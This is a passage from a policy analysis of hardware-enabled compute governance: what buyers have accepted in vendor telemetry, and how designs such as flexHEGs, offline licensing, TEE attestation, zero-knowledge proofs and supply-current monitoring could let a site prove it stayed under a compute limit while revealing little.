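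The parties still disagree about how long Microsoft should keep diagnostic data. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) rated the 18-month retention of Copilot usage data a medium risk, down from high. Michael Kimmijser, who leads Microsoft's public-sector business in the Netherlands, reported in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (2026) that a reassessment in May 2026 still allowed schools and government bodies to use Copilot but left that risk at medium. He defended the retention period as consistent with the GDPR.

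The Dutch government is a different kind of buyer from a bank or hospital, and its main concern was employees' personal data, which a bank's compute total does not contain. Its behaviour is still informative because it had strong objections and considerable bargaining power. It asked Microsoft to disclose what it collected, collect less and restrict how it used the data. It accepted a compromise on each request and did not demand an end to reporting.

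### Nvidia's licence servers

Nvidia already runs a form of metering for software on its GPUs. Its virtual-GPU software lets several virtual machines share one physical GPU, which is useful to hospitals and engineering firms whose staff work on remote desktops. Each virtual machine needs a licence to use all the software's features. The same licensing system covers Nvidia AI Enterprise, a software suite for running AI on accelerators.

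In the usual process described in Nvidia's *Delegated License Service User Guide*, a virtual machine contacts a licence server when it starts and borrows a licence from the customer's pool. When it shuts down, it returns the licence so that another machine can use it. The server has to track how many licences are in use, but it does not need information about what the machines are computing.

Nvidia can host the licence server on its licensing portal, or customers can run it in their own data centres. The hosted version spares customers from downloading and uploading licences by hand. Nvidia's *License Server Overview (Legacy)* recommends the local version for offline or air-gapped sites. Customers must maintain a local server themselves. Nvidia would still know how many licences it had sold, but the record of which machines borrowed them, and when, can stay on site.

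A third option is to install a licence file on the isolated machine itself, so there is no server and no borrowing to record. The vendor loses the convenience of a shared pool but can still sell to a customer that allows no network connection.

This is the commercial system most similar to the offline licensing proposed for chips, but Nvidia's licence unlocks software features for a virtual machine and does not control whether the chip runs. The local server shows that Nvidia is willing to enforce a commercial licence inside a customer's site. It provides little evidence about whether a defence contractor would accept a licence that could halt its accelerators.

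### The disconnected version of Azure Local

Azure Local lets organisations run Microsoft's cloud services on their own hardware. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) wrote in November 2025 that the product had always required a persistent connection to Microsoft's cloud, with limited support for working offline. That requirement had ruled out some of the most secretive customers for years. Microsoft had just released a preview of an air-gapped version, but customers needed special permission to use it.

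Microsoft made the disconnected version generally available in February 2026. Microsoft (2026) acknowledged that some customers cannot accept external dependencies and deliberately restrict their connections. Techzine's *Microsoft Azure Local, 365 Local generally available* named governments, defence, critical infrastructure and regulated industries as the intended users. Customers can now choose a connected, intermittently connected or fully disconnected system.

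The offline product may be less capable. Computer Weekly's *Azure Local Disconnected looks the part for sovereignty. It isn’t*, an opinion piece from the month after the launch, argued that the product was not ready for general release. It cited limits on the number of clusters and the lack of a service for managing applications, and argued that large installations could not be truly disconnected. In April, Microsoft announced that Azure Local could scale to thousands of machines, but the announcement also covered connected systems.

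Microsoft evidently expected enough demand to justify building an offline product, but that demand is only indirect evidence of how customers view metering. A ministry might want to cut its connection to Azure even if Microsoft collected no measurements, because the connection also exposes customers to outages, attacks and orders from foreign courts.

### Stated objections and actual choices

Surveys of regulated firms could fill some of the gaps in this evidence, particularly on how many customers refuse telemetry and why, but people can object strongly to a product and still buy it. In late 2018, most Dutch officials would presumably have told a pollster that they would not accept software that secretly recorded their staff's activity, yet their government kept using Office while it negotiated.

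Survey answers would depend heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents asked "Would you buy a chip that reports on your work?" would have to imagine what the chip reports, who receives it and what the alternative costs. A more useful survey would offer a choice between two accelerators, one that reports a monthly compute total and one that doesn't, and vary the difference in price. It would include both security staff and the people who approve purchases, because their priorities differ.

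A survey's sponsor also matters, because companies that sell confidential computing or on-premises systems benefit from a finding that buyers fear outside access, while companies that sell monitoring benefit from a finding that they don't. A survey can show which features worry buyers most, but it is much weaker evidence of how many sales a vendor would lose over them.

### The conditions that buyers accepted

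The table compares the four cases in which a vendor collects measurements or controls licences. It omits Azure Local because Azure Local's customers were avoiding a connection, not a particular measurement.

| Case | Purpose | What the vendor can receive | Recipient | Offline option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM mainframes | Billing | A monthly peak for each product, some details by partition, and weekly machine data | IBM | Customer runs the tool itself and can post the machine data |
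| Storage arrays | Maintenance and support | Frequent health readings; for Pure, sometimes application names | The manufacturer and partners | Customer blocks the reports and gets less support |
| Microsoft Office | Maintenance, security and, at first, product development | Thousands of types of event, later reduced | Microsoft | Stand-alone use for confidential work, without some online features |
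| Nvidia licences | Enforcing licences | Which machines borrow licences, and when | Nvidia, or only the customer's own server | Local server or a licence file |

The level of detail of the telemetry does not explain which cases caused trouble. Pure's arrays send reports every 30 seconds that may include the names of the customer's applications, yet Pure sells the arrays with this reporting as a normal part of the service. Pure's customers can read in the terms what the company collects and can switch the reporting off, whereas Dutch officials could do neither with the early version of Office.

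Buyers also seem more willing to share data when it has an obvious connection to a benefit they receive. IBM's customers get a lower bill, and NetApp's get a replacement disk without having to ask. The Dutch negotiators accepted the use of diagnostic data for updates and security but not for advertising or profiling, which would mainly have helped Microsoft.

Contractual limits mattered most where the vendor had at first claimed broad rights. The Dutch contract restricted the purposes for which Microsoft could use data, and its yearly audits let the customer check that Microsoft complied. IBM's retention and audit terms instead let the vendor check the customer. A bank considering a metered accelerator would probably want both kinds of terms in one agreement. That would be consistent with the audit rights that financial rules already lead banks to demand from other suppliers.

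The vendors also support isolated sites instead of requiring a live connection. Isolation usually means slower repairs, extra administration or missing features, and customers have evidently accepted this for at least some of their machines. A defence contractor may block telemetry from one classified network while allowing it everywhere else, so a refusal on one network does not mean the whole company refuses telemetry.

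Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence meets several of these conditions in its voluntary form, but the compulsory version for neoclouds may not.

### Where a government meter differs

A regulator's meter would offer the buyer much less in return. If the meter shows that nobody is using a hospital's accelerators to train a large model, the public benefits, but the hospital still pays for the security review. A government could add an incentive, such as faster export licences or fewer inspections. Some neoclouds may see Nvidia's requirement as a similar trade, since they need its chips.

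The consequences of a bad report also differ. IBM can raise a customer's bill, but a regulator could open an investigation or impose a fine. Buyers have some protection against a vendor that misuses their data, because the vendor risks losing their business. The Dutch government, for example, could at least threaten to try other software. Buyers would not have this protection against an inspector, since few hospitals could threaten to change regulators.

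IBM also trusts its customers more than an AI regulator might be comfortable with. The customer runs the measuring tool on its own computer and can tell it to leave out some unusual events. This works because a false report can at worst lose IBM revenue, which it can recover if it discovers the error. A regulator looking for a secret training run would want a meter that the owner could not alter, because discovering the run six months later might be too late. Such a meter would probably be more intrusive than the ones these buyers have accepted.

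Vendors can remove commercial meters they no longer need. In May 2026, Nvidia made Omniverse, its 3D simulation software, free to use, and customers no longer needed a licence server for it. Buyers cannot expect vendors to remove a meter in this way if it exists to enforce a law.

In some respects, a legal mandate could be easier for a bank to accept than a vendor's request. It would override many confidentiality duties and would also apply to the bank's competitors, so no bank would be at a disadvantage for disclosing its figures while others kept theirs secret.

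## Designs that check a rule locally and release only a verdict

Local verification checks a rule on site and releases only a verdict. It aims to combine the tamper-resistant meter a regulator would want with the control over data that banks and hospitals are used to. Researchers have proposed several designs, which differ in what they measure, where the check runs, what leaves the site, who can verify the result and what everyone has to trust.

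### A hospital with a monthly compute limit

To compare the designs, suppose a hospital group owns 64 H100s and must show that it performed fewer than 5 × 10^22 FLOPs in a 30-day month. At 10^15 FLOPs per second each, the chips could perform at most 1.66 × 10^23 FLOPs in that time. They run at 20% of this maximum on average, so the hospital group's true total is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, about two-thirds of the limit.

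The calculation is a sum and a comparison. If *c*ᵢ is the number of FLOPs that accelerator *i* performed during the month, the total is:

*C* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₆₄

The hospital has met the rule if *C* < *L*, where *L* is the limit.

The counts could come from the chip's own counters for arithmetic operations. Software with access to every instruction sent to the chip could also calculate them, since multiplying an *m* × *n* matrix by an *n* × *p* matrix takes about 2*mnp* FLOPs. A cruder method is to multiply the chip's peak speed by its running time and average utilisation.

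At the end of the month, the hospital could release a message like this:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Total compute below 5 × 10^22 FLOPs | States what the software checked |
| Period | 1–30 November 2026 | Ties the verdict to one month |
| Machines | Hash of a list of 64 accelerator identities | Shows which chips the total covers |
| Challenge | A random number from the regulator | Stops the hospital from reusing an old message |
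| Verdict | Rule met | Gives the result |
| Signature | A code that only the trusted hardware can produce | Shows that nobody altered the message |

The regulator learns only that the total was below the limit, and the 64 counts stay at the hospital. But the message covers only the machines on the list. If the group kept another 16 accelerators in a different building, it could break the rule even though every field in the message was accurate. The regulator therefore needs another source, such as sales records, to find out how many chips the hospital owns.

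### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would build the check into a sealed unit around the accelerator. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), presented them as a way to check compliance without chip registries, location tracking or human inspections. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) concluded that early versions probably could not achieve all of this. They still wanted the device to perform its basic functions without needing to contact an authority, but they expected inspectors to visit occasionally, which would require a register of who owns the chips and where they are.

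The main component is the guarantee processor, a small, separate processor between the accelerator and everything else. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, run the rule and sign the result. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest building it into the network card, which already handles traffic between servers. Another company could then add it without redesigning the accelerator.

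A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips. One version has a fine conductive mesh in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance, which causes the unit to erase its signing keys. The unit could also destroy the accelerator, for example by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. The hospital only has to prove what it did in the past, so an enclosure that shows visible signs of tampering would be enough. Either kind has to let heat escape, which is difficult when a single B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts.

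### From receipts to a verdict

Guarantee processors keep "receipts", which are signed records of what data an accelerator processed and how. For a compute limit, Petrie and Aarne propose a log with one entry per accelerator. Each entry holds a 16-byte session number, a 12-byte FLOP count and one bit that marks the source as an accelerator. An eight-byte count would overflow after about five hours at an H100's peak speed. The hospital's 64 entries total about 1,800 bytes.

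The method works as follows:

1. Each accelerator restarts with its memory empty. Its guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets the count to zero.
2. The count rises as the accelerator works.
3. When an accelerator sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches the whole log.
4. The receiving processor adds any sessions it has not seen before. For those it already has, it keeps the higher count.
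5. At the end of the month, one guarantee processor collects the final count from every session, adds them up and compares the total with the limit.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 FLOPs and passes its result to another, which performs 1,000 and passes the work back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would receive a total of 3,000 and add its own 2,000 again. With separate entries, the log shows 2,000 for the first chip and 1,000 for the second.

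Petrie and Aarne designed the first four steps to count the computation behind a particular model, and the fifth step adapts them to a whole site. The hospital would have to keep the last count from each session, because each restart begins a new session. If every accelerator restarted twice in the month, the log would have 192 entries and still take up less than 6 kilobytes.

The hospital's site-wide rule is also easier to check in one respect, because it counts all work on the 64 chips regardless of where the data came from. Under a limit for a single model, a developer could hide the results of an earlier training run in what looks like ordinary new data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would have an auditor vouch for incoming data or make the developer wait before using it.

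Software then turns the receipts into a claim. Petrie and colleagues give the example of three devices that contributed X, Y and Z FLOPs to a result. The guarantee processors can combine their receipts into one for X + Y + Z FLOPs, and then into a statement that the result took fewer than L FLOPs. Only this final statement has to leave the site.

A chip can check a rule automatically only if someone can state the rule precisely. Checking a FLOP limit takes only arithmetic, but a rule that allowed only medical work would be much harder to automate, because the chip has no information about what a hospital will do with a result.

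Anyone with the right public key could check the signature on the verdict. To rely on the verdict, they would also have to trust the guarantee processor's design, the factory that made it, the enclosure and whoever can approve firmware updates. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design, so that experts could compare it with randomly chosen chips, and requiring several parties to approve each update.

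### When a person has to read the receipts

If software cannot decide whether the hospital met a rule, a representative of the regulator could read the receipts. Petrie and colleagues describe a controlled room that the representative can leave with only what they remember. The owner's staff watch to make sure the representative looks only at what the check requires.

In the hospital's case, the representative would see the 64 counts and the sessions they came from, then report "rule met" or "rule not met". The regulator's files would contain the same verdict as before, but one outsider would know roughly how busy each machine had been. The representative could remember a few totals but not a month of power readings. At a classified site, the representative would also need clearance.

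### The cost and readiness of flexHEGs

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and that encrypting only its traffic with the rest of the server would take about 0.5%. They suggest that AI developers might ordinarily tolerate a 1–2% rise in costs, or 5% if regulations required it.

A prototype that measures power from outside the chip exists, but the complete system does not. The 2024 memo rated the components between 2 and 6 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 to 9, and expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with built-in flexHEGs would replace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after work starts. A version that fits existing machines could arrive sooner.

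An air-gapped site could release the short verdict fairly easily, but bringing firmware in may be more of a burden. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor might block the accelerator unless its owner installs an update every three months or so, and staff at an isolated site would have to carry each update in by hand.

### Offline licensing

Offline licensing enforces the limit in advance, so the hospital does not have to prove anything at the end of the month. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) contains the most detailed early design. Each licence is a small signed file that lists one chip's identity, a licence number and a permitted number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work).

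When the chip starts, it checks that the licence names the right device, that the licence number is higher than any used before and that the regulator's signature is genuine. It then records the licence as used, adds the licensed cycles to its allowance and begins counting down. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it finds another valid licence.

The hospital sends a request listing 64 device identities and receives 64 licences. No usage log goes to the regulator, and there is no month-end verdict because a chip that has used up its allowance cannot continue. If every hospital automatically received the same monthly allowance, even the request would reveal very little.

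Counting clock cycles causes a problem in this example because cycles measure time, so the regulator has to assume that the chip might do the maximum amount of work in each one. An equal share of the limit is 7.8 × 10^20 FLOPs per accelerator. An H100 running at maximum throughput, at about 1.7 billion cycles per second, would reach this after 1.3 × 10^15 cycles, or nine days. If the meter runs whenever the chip is on, the hospital's machines would stop on the tenth day, even though its actual monthly total is well below the limit. A meter that counted arithmetic operations would avoid this.

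Petrie also warns that owners could save up licences and keep running after a regulator stopped issuing them. The regulator could prevent this by demanding signed proof that the owner had used its old licences, but that proof would also show roughly how fast the hospital uses its allowance.

According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), offline licensing can work in air-gapped environments, with licences arriving on physical media. This is plausible for the 2024 design, because a site can collect several licences in advance. Offline licensing is less convenient for the design with thousands of security circuits, which Petrie (2025) proposed as a more secure version in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, because each circuit generates a random number and its licence works only with that number. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power.

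In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 circuits per chip and two licences per circuit per day. On those figures, the hospital would send out 128,000 random numbers a day, or about 2 megabytes. A reviewer at an air-gapped site could not tell whether some of them concealed stolen data, because random numbers and encrypted data look the same. Longer-lasting licences would reduce the volume.

The regulator has to trust the chip's meter, its memory of used licences and the feature that stops it from loading altered firmware. The hospital has to trust the regulator to issue licences on time and protect its signing key. Petrie estimated that a robust firmware version would take about six months to develop, and thought the H100 probably had the necessary security features. Intel already sells a related product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra chip functions when the customer buys a licence.

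### How TEE attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can run the hospital's calculation without new hardware around the chip. Attestation lets the regulator confirm which program produced the answer. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the basic procedure, which in practice would run roughly like this:

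1. A security module in the hardware creates a pair of keys. The private key stays inside, and the public key goes to anyone who will need to check signatures.
2. As the machine starts, it takes a hash of each piece of software before running it. It combines each new hash with the previous result, so changing any piece changes the final value, called the measurement.
3. The regulator sends a random challenge.
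4. The module uses its private key to sign the measurement, the challenge and the program's output.
5. The regulator checks the signature with the public key, confirms that the challenge is the one it sent and compares the measurement with the value expected for the approved software.

The hospital and the regulator would first agree on a short program that reads 64 counts, adds them and prints "rule met" or "rule not met". Both could read its source code. After the program ran, the hospital would add the measurement of the software to the verdict message and release it.

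The same technology can protect both parties' secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that each party can encrypt its data so that only an approved program on particular hardware can read it. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, running safety tests on an AI model without exposing the tests or the model.

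Attestation shows that the agreed program ran, but not that its inputs were true. If the hospital could enter 64 invented counts, the hardware would still sign the false verdict. Each count therefore needs a signature from a meter that the hospital cannot alter. The usage readings in Fleet Intelligence appear to lack such a signature. Because full confidential-computing mode switches off Nvidia's detailed counters, the program might need another source of counts, such as a record of the instructions sent to each chip.

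When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing was an early release that worked only within a single server. The hospital's 64 accelerators would typically occupy eight servers, but the check would still be possible because each server could sign its own subtotal and one program could add the eight subtotals.

The regulator has to trust the chip vendor and the TEE, although researchers have repeatedly found flaws in TEEs. Adding 64 numbers takes almost no time, but running the hospital's normal work in confidential-computing mode slows data transfer to and from the GPU. Air-gapped sites can use attestation if they keep a local table of public keys. Nvidia already supports such local checks, although the check in Fleet Intelligence depends on an online service.

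### Workload certificates

A monthly total says nothing about what the computation was for. Baker and colleagues propose certificates that also describe each job, as one way for countries to verify agreements about AI. In their design, firmware and an operating system that the owner cannot replace would do the following:

1. The owner loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference. The declaration also says where in memory the model's weights and data will be.
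2. The software compares the declaration with the code and the movement of data. Training, for example, has accelerators repeatedly combining their results to update the weights.
3. The software tests whether the job obeys the rule.
4. The hardware signs a certificate and adds one to a secure counter, so that a missing certificate would leave a gap.

The tests could run directly on the owner's machines. If the regulator wanted to keep its tests secret, they could run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) that released only a few bits of output. A third option would be to save signed logs and check them later on a separate cluster that both sides trust.

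Certificates could also show that no job is missing. The hospital's 64 accelerators provide 46,080 accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the certificates show 14,000 hours of scan analysis, 6,000 of transcription, 5,000 of training for research and 21,080 of idle time. These add up to 46,080, which leaves no time for a hidden job.

The certificates need FLOP counts as well as hours, because the hours alone would not prove that the hospital stayed below its limit. If the accelerators had run at full speed for all 25,000 working hours, they would have performed 9 × 10^22 FLOPs, almost twice the limit. A less busy hospital could rely on hours alone, because 64 chips that work for fewer than 13,889 hours in total cannot reach the limit of 5 × 10^22 FLOPs.

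If software combined the certificates on site, the hospital could release the same message as before and add only the line "46,080 accelerator-hours accounted for". Releasing the individual certificates would reveal how much training the hospital did, which it might prefer to keep private.

A limited version of such certificates already exists as open-source software, but Baker and colleagues consider today's AI chips unlikely to be secure enough for a complete one. The software would also have to recognise weights and data that an owner had deliberately disguised. One way to confirm that the approved firmware is always running is to send the machine questions at random times and require quick replies. This may not be possible at air-gapped sites, which have no outside connection. A counter inside the chip that recorded any time spent running other firmware would suit these sites better.

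### Open questions about metering and small sites

O'Gara and colleagues based their report on an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They left open which measurements best capture AI work and how to stop owners from disguising that work. The choice of measurement matters for the hospital, which passes a rule based on FLOPs but would reach a limit on clock cycles after nine days.

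The researchers also asked how TEEs could cover many servers at once, and how anyone could verify a training dataset when each accelerator receives only part of it. It is unclear how much work each licence should allow. Small allowances give the regulator more control, but owners have to renew their licences more often. The researchers want designers to accommodate air gaps where possible, though they accept that this will not always work.

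To protect privacy, O'Gara and colleagues would monitor only the highest-risk hardware. The hospital might then fall outside the rules. Baker and colleagues, for example, limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Even at their theoretical maximum speed, 64 H100s would need almost five years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs.

A small site might therefore need to prove only its size. O'Gara and colleagues describe a "fixed set" of accelerators that exchange data quickly with one another but have a slow connection to other machines. Petrie and colleagues suggest that owners who can prove such an arrangement might not have to report on their work in detail. The hospital's verdict would be "no more than 64 accelerators connected", and nobody would need to measure its workloads. Proving this would be harder for a hospital that rents 64 accelerators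 in a data centre with thousands.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the information behind it. The hospital could prove that 64 numbers add up to less than 5 × 10^22 while keeping every number secret. The proof itself relies on mathematics, so the person checking it does not have to trust a chip vendor's TEE.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main steps. The hospital first makes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the 64 counts that prevents the hospital from changing them later. It then writes the calculation as a set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all.

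Many systems check sums with a method called sumcheck, which reduces a sum of 2^*n* terms to *n* short rounds. In each round, the prover answers a random challenge from the verifier, which halves the remaining problem. A prover who lies about the sum will almost certainly fail a challenge. The hospital has 64 counts, or 2^6, so it would need six rounds. More equations would show that the hidden total is below the limit.

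The outgoing message contains the statement, the fingerprint and the proof, which anyone can check. The proof cannot show that the counts were accurate, so the accelerators would have to sign them, and the hospital would also prove that the signatures were valid.

Most research on zero-knowledge proofs for AI tries to prove the AI computation itself, which is much more expensive. Xia and colleagues collected the following costs in November 2026. (A token is a word or part of a word, and fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.)

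| What the proof covers | System | Time to produce the proof | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 13-billion-parameter model reading 2,048 tokens | zkLLM | About 13 minutes | One A100 |
| GPT-2, a small language model, generating text | DeepProve | One minute for up to 174 tokens | One server without GPUs |
| Gemma 4 31B generating text | Attestable | One second for 53 tokens | One H100 |
| One fine-tuning step for a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters | VeriLoRA | 2 to 4 minutes | One A100 |

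The systems use different hardware and security settings, so the figures are only a rough guide to which is fastest. Checking a proof usually takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds. Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. Xia and colleagues found that a GPU with 40 GB of memory could not generate the proof for one fine-tuning setup of a 13-billion-parameter model, but an 80 GB GPU could.

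Proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to the hospital's 5,000 hours of training, the proofs would need five million accelerator-hours, or almost nine years on all 64 chips. They still wouldn't answer the regulator's question, because proving that certain jobs ran does not rule out other jobs.

The hospital would do better to prove only the monthly sum. That involves 64 additions, a comparison and 64 signature checks, which should take far less computation than proving that a language model processed a single page. An air-gapped site could send the proof out on a disc, but reviewers would have to approve a file that looks random to them.

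### Comparing declared work with supply current

Like Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, the declared-workload check uses electrical measurements from outside the chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested it on a single Nvidia H200 in November 2026. The operator declares what the GPU will do, and an inspector records the current the GPU draws during that work. Software later looks for any current that differs from the recordings.

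Kimpson clamped a probe around the GPU's power supply and took about 200,000 samples a second, collecting 23.4 hours of data. The declared activities were reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. For each five-second window, software calculated 25 statistics describing the shape and rhythm of the current. A model trained only on declared work then scored how unusual each window was. To avoid alarms over brief oddities, the monitor raised one only when it flagged three of five successive windows.

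When declarations were honest, the system wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows while the GPU was generating text and 0.1% while it was idle. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but the same rate across the hospital's 46,080 accelerator-hours would produce about 5,200 false alarms a month. Investigating them might require the detailed job records that the hospital hoped to keep private.

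The test used one small language model, and the hospital would need recordings of its scan analysis, transcription and research. The check also doesn't measure the amount of work, only the type, so the hospital would calculate a monthly total by multiplying the hours spent on each declared job by that job's FLOPs per hour and adding the results. The message could read "only declared work detected; total below limit".

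In Kimpson's set-up, the inspector receives the full recording of the current. For the hospital, that would be about 66 terabytes a month, and the recording could reveal much more than the verdict. The analysis could instead run in a sealed box at the hospital that deletes the recording after calculating the statistics. The regulator would have to trust the box and the probe, and the hospital would need assurance that the box released only the verdict.

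### Disclosure, cost and readiness compared

The table assumes that the regulator already knows how many accelerators the site has.

| Design | What leaves the site | Overhead | Maturity | Air-gapped site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG with an automatic check | A signed verdict | Roughly 0.5–3% of computing power for encryption, plus the enclosure | Early prototype of one part | Suitable, if staff carry updates in |
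| FlexHEG with a person reading receipts | A verdict, plus what the person remembers | The same, plus staff time | Same hardware, simpler software | Suitable, if the person has clearance |
| Offline licensing | Requests for licences, but no usage log | Little computing power, but chips stop without a licence | Detailed designs; Intel sells a related product | Suitable for licences obtained in advance; awkward if chips must send random numbers |
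| TEE attestation | A signed verdict and a software measurement | Small for the check; slower data transfers for normal work | On sale, but without trusted compute counts | Suitable with a local table of keys |
| Workload certificates | A verdict, or a certificate for each job | No published measurement | Limited open-source version | Possible without random remote queries |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the monthly total | A verdict and a proof | Probably small | Proof methods exist, but trusted counts do not | Possible, but reviewers cannot read the proof |
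| Zero-knowledge proof of the AI work | A proof for each job | About 1,000 times the original work for fine-tuning | Research systems | Possible, but impractical for large jobs |
| Supply-current check | A verdict if the analysis runs on site; otherwise a full recording | No load on the GPU, but a probe for each one and false alarms to investigate | One test on one GPU | Possible, if inspectors can enter and the recordings stay inside |

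## Whether local verification answers the objections

Under the designs in the previous section, a hospital or bank would send out one short message instead of thousands of readings. The third premise of the argument for refusal is that buyers would object anyway. Most of their likely objections concern who can change the device that produces the verdict, who can inspect it, and what happens when it makes a mistake. Researchers who favour hardware checks have raised many of these problems themselves and proposed answers to some.

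### What a verdict gives away

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so a year of monthly verdicts carries at most 12 bits. The total is much lower if the regulator already expects every answer to be "rule met".

Verdicts reveal more when they are given more often. The defence contractor in the earlier example normally does the equivalent of 216 hours of full-capacity work per GPU in 30 days, and its ten-day surge adds 14.4 hours per GPU each day. Suppose it must report daily whether its total for the past 30 days exceeds 300 hours per GPU. The verdict would change on the sixth day of the surge, so the recipient could work out roughly when the surge began. A monthly verdict would hide that timing.

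A regulator that could choose a new limit for every question would learn even more. For the hospital group with 64 H100s, the monthly total must lie between zero and 1.66 × 10^23 FLOPs. A regulator could find the total to within 0.1% of the hospital group's capacity in ten questions by asking whether it is below the midpoint and then halving the remaining range each time. The device should therefore answer only questions the owner agreed to in advance, on a fixed schedule.

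A fixed message format also limits what a malicious device could leak, though a signature looks random and could hide a few bytes of data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for large AI data centres. In its design, the inspector receives only hashes of the traffic entering and leaving the site. A passive splitter on the optical fibre gives the owner a copy of everything the inspector receives, and another component evens out the timing of the messages so that delays cannot encode data.

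Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that restricted formats are not enough, because even a restricted output conveys something about the user's data. Their system, built for AI services that run inside a TEE, logs the exact contents, recipient and reason for each disclosure before the data leaves. The user can read the log, and the service provider cannot alter it unnoticed. On an H100 in confidential-computing mode, this added 0.44% to the time an AI agent took to complete a set of tasks. The log lets the user discover a leak afterwards but does not prevent it. A hospital that releases one verdict a month can read each message before sending it, which could stop a leak before it happens.

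With these limits, a verdict on total compute should trouble few banks or hospitals. A classified site is different because the regulator needs to know the number of accelerators to interpret the verdict, and that number may itself be secret.

### Updates that change the rule

A buyer might accept a device that checks total compute and later find that it also labels workloads. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021) raises the same concern about software that scans the contents of people's phones. It argues that only a policy decision stops such a scanner from searching for other material, and only the lack of a software update stops it from searching other kinds of file. The concern applies especially to flexHEGs, because their designers want the rules to be easy to change as AI develops.

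Petrie and Aarne propose that the device accept an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. Any *n* − *k* + 1 of the parties could then block an update by withholding their signatures. For example, the five parties might be a regulator, a chip vendor, a testing laboratory, a banking association and a hospital association. If an update needs four signatures, the two associations can block it together. If it needs only three, the other three parties can approve it without them.

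Small changes, such as adjusting a limit within an agreed range, could need fewer signatures than a new version of the whole system. An update could also change who must approve later updates, so buyers would want such a change to need the most signatures. Nobody has yet promised buyers a vote, and Petrie and colleagues leave open who would control the rules, mentioning possibilities from the chip's owner to a group of states.

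Owners have more power if the device only produces evidence and cannot stop the accelerator. They can decline an update, and the signed verdict will show which version of the rules the device checked. The regulator may then reject the verdict as out of date, but the device will not have started collecting anything new without the owner's consent. Letting owners decline updates does not work for a device that enforces rules, because they could escape a stricter rule by never installing it. Petrie and Aarne would therefore tie operating licences to a minimum software version.

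A buyer who can veto a wider report could also delay an urgent security fix. Petrie and colleagues suggest a permanent minimum set of permitted uses that later updates could not remove, which they compare to a bill of rights. But if that permanent part had a flaw, nobody could reliably fix it without the owners' cooperation.

### Hardware that the buyer cannot inspect

A bank's engineers can read the checker's published source code and use attestation to confirm that this code is running, but they still have to trust that the chip works as its maker describes. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z (2026) calls hardware auditability the biggest problem with this use of TEEs. Customers cannot see how a vendor designs and manufactures its chips, or what happens to them in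 the supply chain.

A few vendors create or certify the signing keys that make attestations believable, and anyone who gained control of a vendor's certification system could sign a false attestation without having the chip. A false attestation could mislead a regulator about what a bank is running. It could also lead the bank's staff to believe that the agreed checker is running when a different program is reading their data.

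Even a genuine attestation covers only the software and settings that the hardware measures. Gloria Z cites a Trail of Bits security audit of WhatsApp's private AI service that emphasised gaps in measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. If the measurement leaves out the setting that controls what a checker reports, someone could make the checker report more without changing the attestation.

Ansari treats the repeated flaws in Intel's SGX, an early TEE, as a warning and judges that TEEs on accelerators need more research before regulators can rely on them. Recent physical attacks have also extracted secrets from TEEs, which is especially worrying for customers whose machines are in someone else's building.

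One answer is to publish the hardware's design. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra do this for security chips, and some of their work is used in commercial products, including Chromebooks. Laboratories would still have to check that the manufactured chips match the published design.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest certification similar to FIPS 140, the US government standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys. When they wrote in 2025, only four products had its highest rating, and the makers disclosed little about the products' physical defences. Another suggestion is to combine three processors from different manufacturers, run the same check on each and accept the majority result. A single compromised processor could not falsify the result, although it might still disrupt the accelerator.

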